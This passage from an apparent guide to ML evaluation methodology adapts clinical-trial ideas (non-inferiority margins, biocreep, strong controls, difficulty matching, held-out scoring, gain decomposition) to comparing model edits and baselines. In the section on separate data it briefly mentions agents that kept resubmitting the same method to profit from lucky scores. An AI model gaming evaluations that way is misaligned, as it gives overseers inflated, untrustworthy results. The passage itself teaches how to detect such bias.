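Here p is the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right, and 2.49 corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model and an 80% chance of passing one that is truly equal. At a typical p of 0.14 on MMLU, the test needs 962 questions for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. It needs more questions if the edited model is slightly worse.

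The formula depends on disagreement because gains and losses on individual questions cancel out in the average. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions, although 9.12% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right. A 2-point margin would have required 2,730 questions.

#### Choosing the margin

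A margin can be too generous, and nobody can derive the right one from the data alone, so regulators insist on choosing it in advance. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages later changes because it is hard to show that the results didn't influence them. It also rejects setting a margin merely because an affordable trial could meet it. For *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in language models that use software tools, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 percentage points after the results were in. All five comparisons met it, and the paper honestly labels the analysis exploratory.

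*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data would support instead of choosing a threshold. This is informative and easy for other evaluators to copy, but it doesn't settle whether a loss of that size is acceptable.

Small losses within the margin can also add up. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, the newest drug can end up much worse than the first. Researchers call this biocreep. Similarly, a model's control score could fall from 50 to 46, 42 and then 38 over three updates, with each drop within a 5-point margin. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends tying margins to the original drug's results against placebo. For a model, that would mean comparing every update with the first version.

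#### Tests that can't detect a loss

A careless trial makes two drugs look alike. In most research this counts against the person making the claim, but in a non-inferiority trial it helps them, because they are claiming that the new drug is not much worse than the existing one. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients end up taking the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

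A control already at its floor is the extreme case. GPT-2 small scores 0.0% on arithmetic, so it would pass any margin after any ablation. An evaluator can check that a test is able to detect a loss by including a system known to be worse. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which tests how well models turn written rules into workflows, did this with 635 rules and a margin of 5 points. A system built on GPT-5.3 passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2. The best system built on the older GPT-4.1 failed and would have needed a margin of 12 points, so the test could detect a loss of the relevant size.

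### Choosing a control that is hard to beat

Choosing the control before seeing the results prevents people from trying several and keeping the weakest. In *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* (2026), a study of how one model learns from another, the researchers went further and wrote their decision rules as computer code before the data arrived. After three training runs per condition, one comparison had an absolute test statistic of 2.77, against a threshold of 2.78. The researchers added runs, up to a preset limit of five, and disclosed the change. The advance commitment made that decision visible, but committing in advance can't turn a poor control, such as a waiting list, into a good one.

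The control should be the strongest one available. When similar drugs differ in their effects, the FDA suggests it may be reasonable to compare a new drug with the one that has the largest estimated effect. In machine learning, the equivalent control is the best existing method, tuned as much as the new one. This takes a lot of work, and people may disagree about which method is best.

Tuning each method separately, with the same budget, is fairer than giving both the same settings. A shared setting can change the difference between the methods even though it applies to both. In the learning-rate study, changing one shared setting moved accuracy by 6.68 points under one method and 2.89 under the other, so the difference between them shifted by 3.79 points, with a standard error of 1.69.

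#### Matching on difficulty

A control made of easier or harder questions mixes difficulty into the difference. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a correction for a score that estimates how much a model gains from having seen test questions during training. The raw score is the model's accuracy on the quarter of questions that look most familiar from its internal activity, minus its accuracy on the quarter that look least familiar. Easy questions may also look familiar, because they are often short and formulaic. To remove this effect, an evaluator would:

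1. Give the questions to a panel of models that can't have seen them, for example because they are older than the test.
2. Measure each question's difficulty by the share of the panel that answers it correctly.
3. Resample the two groups so that they are equally difficult, and calculate the difference again.

The paper recommends reporting both differences. Matching discards questions that have no counterpart, which makes the result noisier, and it depends on the panel and the tested model finding the same questions hard.

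Matching should also cover the starting level, because floors and ceilings limit how far a score can move. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) gives the example of a true improvement of 15 points on a scale that ends at 100. The measured gain is 15 points for a patient who starts at 40 or 80, but only 5 for one who starts at 95. Choosing a control task with scores in the middle of the scale avoids this, but may rule out the task an evaluator cares about most. Measuring probability instead of accuracy, as Huang did, sometimes lets the evaluator keep that task.

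#### Several controls and the worst result

With several controls, an evaluator can report the result against the one that is hardest to beat:

D<sub>worst</sub> = T − max(C₁, C₂, …, C<sub>k</sub>)

If the target scores 80 and the controls score 40, 50 and 62, the differences are 40, 30 and 18, and the reported score is the smallest, 18. Weakening either of the first two controls doesn't change that score. Weakening the third raises it, but only to 30, because the second control then becomes the strongest. For ablations, where the score subtracts the control's loss, the control to use is the one that loses most.

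The rule fails if every control is weak in the same way. For example, random sets of heads of the same size are all easy comparisons, so using a hundred of them is little better than using one. Adding heads from the same layers as the target helps more. The rule also tends to understate the difference, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With five equally good controls and a standard error of 2 points each, the highest score will be about 2.3 points above the controls' true level on average, which could hide a small real effect.

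#### Separate data for choosing and scoring

Choosing the best result and reporting its score on the same data inflates the score. Someone who tries ten equivalent controls and keeps the lowest-scoring one benefits from luck, as did the agents that kept resubmitting the same method. Measuring the chosen control again on new data removes this bias.

*Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) describes the same problem with changes to a system for assessing suicide risk. One change produced an average gain whose confidence interval excluded zero in the team's own tests, but their score fell by 0.0261 when they submitted it to a competition. The team may have selected a change that had done well by luck. Or the competition may have measured something slightly different, a problem that new data of the same kind wouldn't fix.

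Bjerregaard and colleagues measure how selective the best available edits are by picking edits using some repeats of the experiment and scoring them on the others. They then swap the two groups and average the results. Each score uses only part of the data, and splitting a test set in half without swapping raises the standard error by about 41%.

### An audit that splits the gain

An evaluator can check any reported gain in a target-minus-control difference with a short calculation from four scores: the target and control scores before the change (T₀ and C₀) and after it (T₁ and C₁).

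1. Score both versions with the same code and the same questions. In Singh's tests, changing only the rule for extracting answers moved one model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its output was identical.
2. Recalculate the new difference with the control held at its original value, as T₁ − C₀.
3. Split the gain into a target part, T₁ − T₀, and a control part, C₀ − C₁. The two add up to the whole gain.

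| Change from 80 and 50 | Gain in D | Target part | Control part | D with the control held at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target improves, 90 and 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Control worsens, 80 and 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Both worsen, 60 and 15 | 15 | −20 | 35 | 10 |

The part of a gain that comes from a lower control score may be real, but the evaluator should explain it, for example with evidence that a probe now memorises less on the real task as well. The evaluator should give this explanation separately from any claim that the target improved.

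Normalised scores need more care, because the split depends on which change is applied first. In the earlier example of performance gap recovered, the ceiling was 90. A worse teacher lowered the baseline from 70 to 60 and the student from 80 to 77, and the score rose from 0.50 to 0.57. If the student changes first, with the baseline held at 70, the score falls to 7/20, or 0.35, so the student part is −0.15 and the baseline part is +0.22. If the baseline changes first, the parts are −0.10 and +0.17. The student part is negative in both orders because the student got worse, and the evaluator can report both versions or their average.

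Taking the logarithm of a speed-up splits it exactly into a sum of contributions. In the *AutoTuneBench* example, tuning contributed a factor of 2.03 to the reported speed-up of 10.6. Since log 2.03 is 30% of log 10.6, tuning accounts for about 30% of the speed-up on a log scale, and the choice of a slow reference accounts for the rest.
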